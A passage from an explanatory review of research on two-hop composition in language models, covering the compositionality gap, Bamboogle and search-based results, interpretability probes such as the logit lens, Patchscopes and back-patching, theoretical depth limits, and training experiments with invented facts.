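| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

If each model could do the steps for about half of the 400 examples, the margin of error on a difference between two gaps would be nine or ten points. The drop for OpenAI is far larger than that, but the drop for DeepSeek is close enough to it that chance is hard to rule out. Each row also compares two different models, so some of the change may come from differences in training rather than the written steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to speculate about the exact causes of o4-mini's results because the model is proprietary.

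Both reasoning models still have a larger gap than GPT-4o had when it wrote out the steps on SOCRATES. They aren't necessarily worse at composition, because the strict scoring of these tasks rejects some good answers, and more reasoning can do little to prevent that. The 2,000-token limit may also have cut some answers short.

Yu and colleagues avoid comparing different models by switching the reasoning mode of one model, Qwen3-8B, on and off. They used questions about the order of historical events and counted only those that passed their checks for stable knowledge. On questions needing four to eight facts, reasoning fixed 23 of 32 failures, or 72%. They summarise the effect as a three- to fivefold reduction in failures. Their failure rates suggest a wider range: on four-fact questions the rate halved, from 56.8% to 28.6%, and on eight-fact questions it fell to a quarter, from 92.3% to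 23.1%. (The rates cover slightly different questions, because the model's answers about single facts also changed with reasoning on.)

This experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning, since the standard prompt already allowed up to four sentences. The questions also have no bridge entity. They require a model to keep track of several dates and compare them, and writing the dates down presumably helps because the model can refer back to them. Longer reasoning didn't help equally with all the questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B failed only 4.0% of the questions about sorting events by date, but 53.1% of those about which events came after a given one.

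A plain instruction to reason had a smaller effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a model without a reasoning mode, reducing its failure rate from roughly 70–75% to 43.2%. Training the same model to imitate written solutions slightly raised its failure rate on four-fact questions, from 69.8% to 76.9%. So a model can learn to produce text that looks like reasoning without getting better at reaching the answer.

### Bamboogle

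Templated questions are also a weak test of whether a model can work out the steps, because every question in a category breaks down the same way. Press and colleagues wrote the 125 questions in their second set, Bamboogle, by hand. One is about the father of the father of computer science, which means Julius Turing, the literal father of the field's figurative father, Alan Turing. A template is unlikely to produce a question like that.

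The questions are varied but few, so each one is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a score near 80% has a margin of error of about seven points. Writing questions by hand doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a model could have seen the head and answer entities together in training.

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Bamboogle without search. They asked each question directly, then supplied the correct sub-questions for the model to answer in one reply, and finally asked each sub-question separately.

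| Model | Direct | Sub-questions in one reply | Sub-questions one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |

These are shares of all the questions, but the last column allows a rough estimate of the compositionality gap. A model that gets the answer one sub-question at a time presumably knows both facts. Llama did this for 68.3% of the questions and answered at most 45.5% of them directly, so its gap is at least

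(68.3 − 45.5) / 68.3 ≈ 33%

The same calculation gives at least 48% for Qwen and 3% for GPT-5.1.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models such as GPT-5.1 have internalised the reasoning, which would leave little for written sub-questions to add. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.1, which they ran at medium reasoning effort, could write hidden steps before its "direct" answers too, so the comparison may have been between two kinds of written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, failed most of the two-hop questions in the January 2026 test when it had to answer immediately, which also makes it doubtful that models of that generation no longer needed the steps.

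Gemini scored 8.1 points lower with sub-questions, a difference of only about ten questions. Errors in the first step could explain the drop, because once a model has written a wrong bridge entity, the next question is about the wrong thing. A direct answer can still be correct without the first fact if the model uses a shortcut, as often happened in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

### Bamboogle with a search engine

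In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly used Bamboogle to test systems that search. *Erase to Improve* (2025), for example, uses it alongside HotpotQA and two other multi-hop sets. Researchers usually score a system by the share of its answers that exactly match the answer key, but some, such as Liu, Zhang and colleagues in *ARBOR* (2026), also have a language model judge whether an answer is correct.

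| System | Model | Exact match | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | not given |
| Search-o1 | QwQ-32B | 56.0% | not given |
| ARBOR | Qwen3-14B | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| Co-E | Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 77.6% |

ARBOR is Liu and colleagues' method for training a model to search. Co-E is Man and Nguyen's system, which needs no training and records what it finds. Man and Nguyen also list the scores for the two older systems. Co-E scores higher on exact matches and ARBOR scores higher on judged answers, but the differences are too small to mean much, and the two papers used different judges. Exact matching can also be harsh, as when Co-E lost a point for answering "2011" because the answer key had "30 June 2011".

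These scores depend heavily on how a system searches. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, exact-match scores range from 31.2%, when Liu and colleagues only prompted it to use a search tool, to 70.0% with Co-E. Co-E reaches that score by calling the model about 204 times per question, mostly to find and filter evidence.

Man and Nguyen sorted 29 of Co-E's wrong answers by cause. In 13 cases, the sources it searched supported a wrong fact. In six, it had the evidence but followed a chain of the wrong length. For example, it went one step too far on the question about the father of computer science and named Turing's grandfather. In four others, the right answer was in its notes, but it wrote something else. A Bamboogle score for a searching system therefore mostly reflects how well it finds facts, but also includes some failures of composition.

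### When the model already has the documents

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the text it retrieves contains the answer. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) tested Llama models on three sets of multi-hop questions, using a system that retrieves about 10,000 tokens of text per question. For 73–84% of the questions the models got wrong, the retrieved text contained the answer. On one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, asking the model to write sub-questions first raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.4% to 52.6% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 48.8% to 56.4%.

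Some of this improvement may come from models declining to answer less often, since the smaller one had declined 46% of those questions when asked directly. On a harder set, Zarrinkia and colleagues had it write the question as a database query before answering. The share of questions it declined fell by 31 points, but its accuracy rose by only five points, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

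In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) used pairs of documents that could be in different languages. They asked, for example, what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she was chief of protocol. They removed any question the models could answer with a document missing, which blocks the shortcut that had undermined HotpotQA.

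Their main model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong, depending on the languages. This is a share of wrong answers, so it isn't comparable with the compositionality gap. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly. When they gave the model the sub-questions, then showed it its own answers before repeating the whole question, its average score on these cases rose from 7.16 to 39.77 F1.

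Meng and colleagues selected these cases because the model had failed on them, so almost any change to the prompt could have raised the score. But supplying the sub-questions also helped on the full set. It's harder to explain why the score stopped at about 40. Giving the model the correct answers to the sub-questions made little further difference on these cases, even though the answer to the last sub-question should also be the answer to the whole question. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from wording or scoring.

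The opposite pattern was more common. In up to 33% of the cases where Gemma answered a multilingual question correctly, it got only the first sub-question wrong, so it failed to name the bridge entity when asked. Yet the document containing that entity accounted for at least a third of the two documents' measured influence on the answer. Adding distracting documents on similar topics also sharply lowered Gemma's score. The model seems to have used information about the bridge entity that it couldn't reliably state, so its written answers to sub-questions are an imperfect guide to how it reaches an answer when it writes no steps.

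## What happens inside a model between the two hops

To learn how a model answers without writing any steps, researchers examine the numbers it computes along the way. They look for signs that the model has identified the bridge entity, then alter those numbers to test whether the answer depends on that entity.

### Reading a layer and changing its contents

After each layer, a model has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the hidden state at the last token into a score for each token the model could write next. The logit lens applies this calculation to the hidden state from an earlier layer, such as layer 15. If "John" scores highly when the prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", that hidden state probably contains information about John Lennon. But the method scores only single tokens,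 and "John" could refer to many other people.

Patchscopes avoids this problem by having the model describe its own hidden state. Researchers copy the state at one token of the question into another prompt. The prompt that Biran and colleagues use gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with the letter "x". The copied state replaces the state at "x", and the model continues the pattern. If it writes that John Lennon was an English musician, the state held enough information to identify him.

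Neither method can show that the model uses Lennon to find his spouse. It might identify Lennon and still take the shortcut from the song title to Yoko Ono. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity for 75% of the questions it answered correctly and 78% of those it got wrong. Failing to find the bridge entity also doesn't prove that it's absent. Patchscopes recovered the final answer from the last token for only 71–86% of correctly answered questions, even though the model computes its answer from that token.

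To test whether the model uses information about the bridge entity, researchers change that information and see how the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with one from another prompt. In attention knockout, they stop one token from attending to another. These tests are stronger evidence than decoding the bridge entity from a layer, but they can also mislead, because a hidden state holds other information that replacing it may change too.

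### Stronger evidence for the first hop than the second

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models, with 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

The test of the first hop compared the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller". If the model works out who the singer is, the logit lens should give "Stevie Wonder" a higher score on the "Superstition" prompt than on the "Thriller" one. But the score could also be higher because the song title and the singer's name often appear together. A second comparison therefore kept the song and changed the relation, for example from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

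For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder. If h is the hidden state and E(h) is that score, the altered state is

h + α∇E(h)

where ∇E(h) is the direction of steepest increase and α is the size of the nudge. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If they did, a stronger internal signal for the bridge entity was helping the model use what it knew about him.

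The table gives the share of prompts with the expected change, at the layer where that share was highest.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

These percentages are easy to misread. Any increase counts, however small, so a model that did nothing relevant would still pass half the time. Suppose the first hop really happens in a share s of prompts and the rest are coin tosses. A result of 71% then means

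s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.71, so s = 0.42

The same rough conversion gives 28% for the second hop in the smallest model and 22% in the largest.

When the researchers changed the song, 46% of prompts passed the tests for both hops in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. The pass rates for the separate hops were 71% and 64%, so about 45% of prompts would pass both tests if the two results were unrelated. The combined figure therefore adds little to the separate ones.

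The averages combine question types with very different results. On up to 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests more than 64% of the time, the rate expected if each hop succeeded in 80% of cases. The evidence was especially strong for questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem. Yang and colleagues examined only one possible pathway, through one layer at a time, so they may have missed other ways the models combined the facts.

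### Finding the bridge entity too late

In June 2024, Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They compared two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

When a model answered correctly, the bridge entity typically became readable at the last token of the head entity in the early layers, around layer 9 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 27 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. Information then passed to the last token of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers, and the answer became readable there around layer 16 in the 7B model and layer 31 in the 70B model. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes a similar division between lower and upper layers in models trained from scratch.

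This order fits the idea that a model may identify Lennon only after the layers that store the fact about his spouse. The timing also gives this idea some support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and 11.9 when it answered wrongly. But in two of the six models, it became readable slightly earlier for wrong answers, so late identification can't fully explain the errors.

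To test the idea, Biran and colleagues used a method they call back-patching. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then let the model continue from there. This sends a state that already identifies Lennon through the layers that might hold the fact about Yoko Ono. The last two columns show how many failures they could repair, depending on which token they changed.

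| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Repaired at the head entity | Repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% | 62% |

The often-quoted figure of 66% is the highest in the table, and the scoring is also lenient, because a failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would appear repairable. The pairs aren't independent, and nobody knows the true rate of accidents, but choosing the layers in advance would give a much fairer estimate. Biran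 and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work.

Where the repairs worked is more persuasive than how many worked. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at the last token worked best when the researchers copied from upper layers into lower ones. Repairs at the head entity didn't work when they pasted into the highest layers, where the model had little computation left. This fits the idea that fixing a failure takes another pass through the earlier layers. Recurrence would also provide that pass, if the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right. But extra computation could help in other ways, so a repair doesn't prove that the model had found the bridge entity too late.

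Some failures may begin before the second hop. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity inside Mistral 7B as it processed SOCRATES questions. Among questions for which the model could recall both facts, they could read out the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. If the model often fails to identify the year, storing the facts about prizewinners in later layers wouldn't be enough to help.

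That test covered only one fairly small model, though, and countries may be easier to find by accident. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that Patchscopes can produce frequent names, such as those of countries and cities, when it reads noisy states from early layers.

### Whether the number of layers is the limit

Biran and colleagues suggest that a model may run out of layers before it finishes both hops. The mathematical limits on composition in shallow models don't apply directly to the models in these experiments.

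*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists many people's mothers and the mothers' professions, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The paper proves that a single attention layer can't reliably answer once the lists are long enough.

The proof imagines three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so to be safe she has to send her entire list. If there are n mothers and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying the right one takes

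log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits

A single attention layer has Faye's problem. It gathers information from both lists at the same time, so it can't use the result of the first lookup to choose what to gather for the second. Suppose the layer has H attention heads, the parallel units that gather information. Each head can pass on d numbers from Faye's list plus one number for their total weight, with p bits for each. The layer can't answer every question correctly if

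H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits. That is not enough once each list has more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 17% on randomly generated lists.

But the argument no longer works if the model has another layer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because the model can find Helen in one layer and look up her profession in the next. The result also concerns facts supplied in the prompt, whereas the compositionality gap usually concerns facts stored in the weights. The difficulty isn't unique to composition either, because the same proof applies to a one-hop question such as "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, provided that the model has to produce the answer at the last token.

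Yang and colleagues note that the theorem is consistent with their poor results on year questions. The connection is weak, because there are only a couple of hundred relevant years, far too few for a layer of ordinary size to reach this limit.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the theory to deeper models. It proves that a model with L layers must grow rapidly with prompt length to compose L functions in sequence, while a model with L + 1 layers can stay small. By that standard, three layers are enough for two hops, and the models Biran and colleagues tested have at least 32.

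The theorem also applies only to extremely long prompts. For two layers, it requires H × d × p to be at most n^(1/256), where n is now the prompt's length in tokens. For a million-token prompt, that limit is about 1.06, which no useful model could satisfy. So the theory supports the idea that depth matters for composition, but it doesn't explain why a model with 32 or 80 layers fails at two hops. The location of the stored facts is a more plausible explanation than the number of layers.

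### Two routes to a correct answer

All this assumes that the model computes the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that whether it does may depend on the task. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on 12 of their tasks, using only examples where the model got both the single steps and the whole task right.

The intermediate result scored 1 if it ever ranked first among the possible tokens in the logit lens, ½ if its highest rank was second, and so on. When the model had to give the opposite of a word in Spanish, the English opposite usually became readable before the Spanish answer. But when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually left no readable trace. For example, the model could answer 1942 for the director of *Cape Fear* without Martin Scorsese's name becoming readable.

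Khandelwal and Pavlick call these routes compositional and direct. Most examples fell clearly into one group, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The intermediate result was easier to detect in one of two arithmetic tasks that differed only in whether the model added 10 or 100 before doubling.

They then looked for something that would predict the route. A model represents each token as a list of numbers when it reads it, called an embedding, and has another list for each token it might write. For some tasks, adding the same set of numbers to every input brings it close to the correct answer. If x is the input's embedding and y is the answer's output list, then

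y ≈ x + t

where t is the same for every example in the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated t from 100 examples and tested how well it worked on the rest.

The better this fixed shift worked, the less often the intermediate result was detectable. The fit of the shift accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75. A natural interpretation is that training gives the model a simple direct mapping for some tasks, and the model composes when it has no such mapping.

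Twelve tasks is a small sample, however, and some of them are closely related, such as giving a word's opposite in Spanish, German or French. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. The relationship was also weaker (r² = 0.30) when the researchers used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens.

The birth-year tasks are harder to interpret because Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the researchers represented every answer by its first token. Film directors' birth years start with only a dozen or so tokens, which probably have similar output lists, so a fixed shift might fit well just because the answers resemble one another. The director's name may also be harder to detect than an English adjective, because the method looks only for its first token, such as "Martin". The model could represent Scorsese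 as a person without giving that token a high score.

### What the route says about accuracy

The visibility of the intermediate result was only weakly related to the model's accuracy. Across the same 12 tasks, the r² was 0.22, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. In the other four models, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found clear traces of the intermediate result in many cases where the model answered incorrectly. A visible bridge entity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

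They used activation patching to test whether the model uses the intermediate result when it is visible. For example, they could take a hidden state from a prompt asking for the opposite of "philosophical" in German and paste it into one asking for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish. If the state encodes "practical" and the model uses it, the output should move towards "práctico", Spanish for "practical".

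On average, the original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95, apparently on a scale where 1 means the top-ranked answer. The score for the Spanish opposite of the new word rose by 0.20, so the model made some use of the pasted intermediate result. But the score for the German answer rose by 0.24, which suggests that the state also contained the German answer or information about which language to use. The effects were smaller for questions about companies, though larger in examples where the intermediate result was visible than where it wasn't.

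When the logit lens shows no trace of Scorsese, the model may still represent him in a form the lens can't detect. In that case, it hasn't skipped the bridge entity, and the route isn't direct. If the model does go from the film to the year without using the director, it has taken a shortcut as defined here, even when its answer is right.

Some routes that skip the expected intermediate result are more limited than others. A remembered link between *Cape Fear* and 1942 doesn't help a model answer a question about a new film. But a model asked to add 100 to a number and then double it can instead double the number and add 200, which works for any number. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

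A useful test would be to teach a model that someone else directed *Cape Fear*, then see whether it gives the new director's birth year or still answers 1942.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) challenges the idea that models work through the hops in order. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, looking for the first bridge entity at the head entity's last token and for the final answer at the prompt's last token. If the model uses each entity to find the next, the bridge entity should become readable before the final answer.

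For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. But for four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The order for many individual questions in Llama 3 also differed from the average.

| Hops | Questions where both were readable | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
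|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% |

The answer came first in more than a third of these two-hop questions, which is hard to reconcile with a model that always completes the first hop before starting the second.

The evidence against the usual order is weaker in GPT-J, where the first bridge entity still appeared before the answer on average, even with four hops. Noise is also a concern, because layer 4 is where Patchscopes is least reliable. When *Layer-Order Inversion* kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the original questions, the average order in Llama 3's four-hop questions stayed reversed, but the difference shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Filtering each question separately left a difference of 0.8 layers.

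The paper proposes that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the one that fits. On this view, Yoko Ono might already be a candidate before the model has identified John Lennon. The bridge entity can still make her more likely to be chosen, but the model doesn't have to finish the first lookup before starting the second.

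To test whether the early candidates affect the answer, the researchers replaced individual hidden states with ones from a run in which they had added random noise to the head entity. They then measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered it more than replacing them at the head entity, especially in questions with more hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less. The paper describes the early signal as something like intuition, but it could equally be the kind of association that SOCRATES is designed to exclude, since the questions in this study had no comparable filter against shortcuts.

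On this account, back-patching might work because pasting a later state into an early layer strengthens the right candidate, not because it lets the model look up a fact it had missed. The repairs that Biran and colleagues found are compatible with both explanations.

### A two-step route and a shortcut together

A model can use both composition and a shortcut on the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found both when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced how internal patterns associated with particular ideas influenced one another. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the idea of Texas combined with the idea of naming a capital to produce "Austin".

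The researchers also tested what caused the model's answers on simpler prompts. Claude normally completed "the opposite of small is" with "large", but when they replaced its internal pattern for opposites with one for synonyms, the answer changed to "little". This predictable change is stronger evidence that the pattern affects the answer than finding the pattern in a layer would be.

Swapping Texas for California also had a predictable effect, so the two-step route could override the shortcut. It is harder to tell how much each route contributed to the original answer, since both favoured Austin. Khandelwal and Pavlick's measure wouldn't settle this either, because it would class the answer as compositional if Texas was clearly readable, even if the shortcut had contributed more.

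## Training experiments that control which facts a model has seen

Nobody knows exactly what text most finished models were trained on, so a correct answer to a two-hop question may come from a memorized association instead of from combining two facts. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing the facts. Suppose they train a model on the invented facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier text can have linked Russ to Showing, so if the model names Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it isn't repeating an association it learned before the experiment.

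A model trained on invented facts can still use shortcuts. It can guess, so its score means little unless we know how often a guess would be right. The new training text can also create an association between Russ and Showing if it mentions them in the same passage. Researchers therefore have to control where each fact appears as well as its content.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues called their result the "two-hop curse" when they first presented it in 2024. They invented 693 chains, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these chains: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

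For 450 of the chains, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. These examples were there to teach the models the skill. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the two single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Each item came in 30 wordings, which gives

(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580

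training examples in all.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, so their compositionality gap was close to 100%.

A model could make some progress while its accuracy stayed near zero, for example if the right city was always its second choice. Balesni and colleagues checked for such progress in the two open models by measuring the loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was about the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled at random between the questions, so the models had not begun to favour the right answer.

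### Two repairs that failed

One possible reason, based on Biran and colleagues' late-bridge account, is that the model may identify Hay only after the layers that store her birthplace. But if that were the only problem, and each fact were equally likely to sit in any layer, the two facts would be in a usable order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than near zero.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions, but it still failed to combine the facts. The procedure also damaged the model's recall of single facts, so the test wasn't clean, but it produced no evidence that order was the main obstacle.

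In the other attempt, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10 when a question mentioned Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the chains in its two-hop training examples but not for the test chains. The experiment therefore can't show whether a clear representation of Hay would have been enough.

### When the same models succeed

Llama 3 did better than chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of composition, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, because a model trained on text that mentions Russ and then Showing can learn a direct link between them. Adding irrelevant details between the two facts, such as Russ's height and his love of bouldering, made little difference. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other couples separated them, and fell to chance with ten other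 couples.

Even the result with three other couples doesn't require composition. Each of those documents names four cities, so a model that remembered only which cities appeared in a document with Russ, and picked one of them at random, would be right 25% of the time.

The model also beat chance with no extra training when the prompt contained the facts for the couple in question and ten other couples, which meant it didn't have to recall anything from its weights. Guessing randomly among the 11 cities in the prompt would be right 9% of the time, so only a score above 9% is evidence that the model connected the facts.

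The most convincing success came on questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked for the creator or release year of her favourite language, which the model could know from its original training. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps.

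That is well above chance, but most of the questions still went wrong. If the model knew both facts for about 64% of the questions, its gap was at least

(64 − 20) / 64 ≈ 69%

Balesni and colleagues' claim that shortcuts can't produce a score above chance here may be slightly too strong. In one set, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess some answers from her name. But a surname gives no such hint about a favourite programming language, and hints of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole result.

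They warn that either kind of experiment could mislead on its own. A researcher who tested only real facts might credit a model with composition when it had simply seen the head and the answer together. Someone who tested only Russ and Hay might conclude that language models can't compose at all, and that people could therefore rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing. That conclusion would be wrong too, because the failure may come from teaching the facts in an artificial way.

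### Small models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that already contains millions of others. To control every fact a model has seen, researchers train a small model from scratch. Most of this work follows *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 random facts per entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. Each entity and relation is a single meaningless token, so a fact looks like "entity 7, relation 31, entity 902".

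The facts were divided into two groups. In-distribution facts, 95% of the total, could appear in training both on their own and in two-hop examples. Out-of-distribution facts appeared in training only on their own. The model was an eight-layer transformer.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from in-distribution facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of the new questions correctly. This delay between memorising the examples and handling new ones is called grokking. On questions built from out-of-distribution facts, the model scored zero and had not improved after 2 million steps.

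Wang and colleagues explain the delayed success by the amount a model has to store. With the proportions in this experiment, the training data contained about 38,000 in-distribution facts and 7.2 times as many two-hop examples. A model that memorised everything would store

38,000 + 273,600 = 311,600

separate items. A model that composed would need at most two copies of each single fact, one for each hop, or 76,000 items. The training method included a penalty on large weights, which favours the more economical solution in the long run. As this account predicts, a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts made the model generalise sooner, while a larger dataset with the same ratio did not.

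The model failed to combine out-of-distribution facts because its upper layers had no copy of them. Its lower layers found the bridge entity, and its upper layers used that entity to find the answer, so the upper layers needed their own copy of any fact used for the second hop. Training never used out-of-distribution facts for a second hop, so it did not push the model to store them in the upper layers.

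A comparison task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a similar model to compare two entities on an attribute, such as age. It learned to do this even for entities whose values had appeared in training only as single facts, not in comparisons. The model could retrieve both values at the same time from the same lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each.

### Which of the two facts matters

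The out-of-distribution test used two unfamiliar facts, so it couldn't show which hop had failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used four tests to separate the hops, and Zhang and colleagues repeated these tests in August 2026. Each test is named with two letters, for the first and second hops in that order, where I means an in-distribution fact and O means an out-of-distribution one.

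| Test | First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| OI | No | Yes | Over 80% |
| IO | Yes | No | Near zero |
| OO | No | No | Near zero |

These results are from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an ordinary eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps. The model had learned every fact, and the questions were new in all four tests. It succeeded when the second fact had appeared in two-hop training and failed otherwise.

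The position of a fact in two-hop training examples also matters. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position only, leaving them in the first. The model still used those facts correctly for the first hop but failed when a question needed them for the second. Facts that appeared more often in the second position also became usable there earlier in training.

In the earlier example, a model that has learned that Hay was born in Showing may still be unable to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse until it has practised finding Hay's birthplace through somebody else, such as her brother or employer. Training included 7.2 two-hop examples per in-distribution fact, so the model practised using each of those facts this way about seven times on average, which is why it could succeed on the II test.

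### Why second-hop facts fail to transfer

The difference between the hops arises because a model processes tokens from left to right. In these experiments, the single fact "Russ, spouse" and the two-hop question "Russ, spouse, birth city" begin with the same two tokens, so the model's hidden state at "spouse" is identical in both cases. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the state used for the first hop.

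The second hop lacks this advantage. When the model sees the single fact "Hay, birth city", the name Hay enters at the bottom layer. The lower layers can retrieve the city, Showing, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. The two-hop question doesn't contain the name Hay, so Hay is represented only by a hidden state in the middle of the model, and the upper layers have to retrieve Showing from that state. They haven't been trained to do this for a fact that appeared only on its own in training.

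Zhang and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the last token from attending to the entity's name. The model failed when they did this in the lower layers but did nearly as well as before when they did it in layers 6 to 8. Two-hop questions gave the opposite result. Blocking attention to the bridge entity hardly mattered in the lower layers but cut accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8. So the model looks up a single fact in its lower layers and carries out the second hop in its upper ones.

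They also trained the upper layers by feeding the names from all the single facts into the middle of the model. Accuracy on the IO test rose from near zero to nearly 100%, with no new two-hop examples. But accuracy on the OI test dropped from over 80% to about 6%, so the extra training fixed the second hop but made the model worse at using unfamiliar first facts.

Success with unfamiliar first facts is also fragile because it depends on the share of facts that are in-distribution. Ye and colleagues found it when the share was 80%, but not when it was 50% or 30%. They argue that the model learns a consistent representation of a bridge entity from the in-distribution facts, and that the representations from the other facts gradually come to match it if there are few enough of them. While the model was still failing the OI test, the logit lens could already recover the right bridge entity for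 81% of the out-of-distribution first facts, so here again the bridge entity could be present without the model being able to use it.

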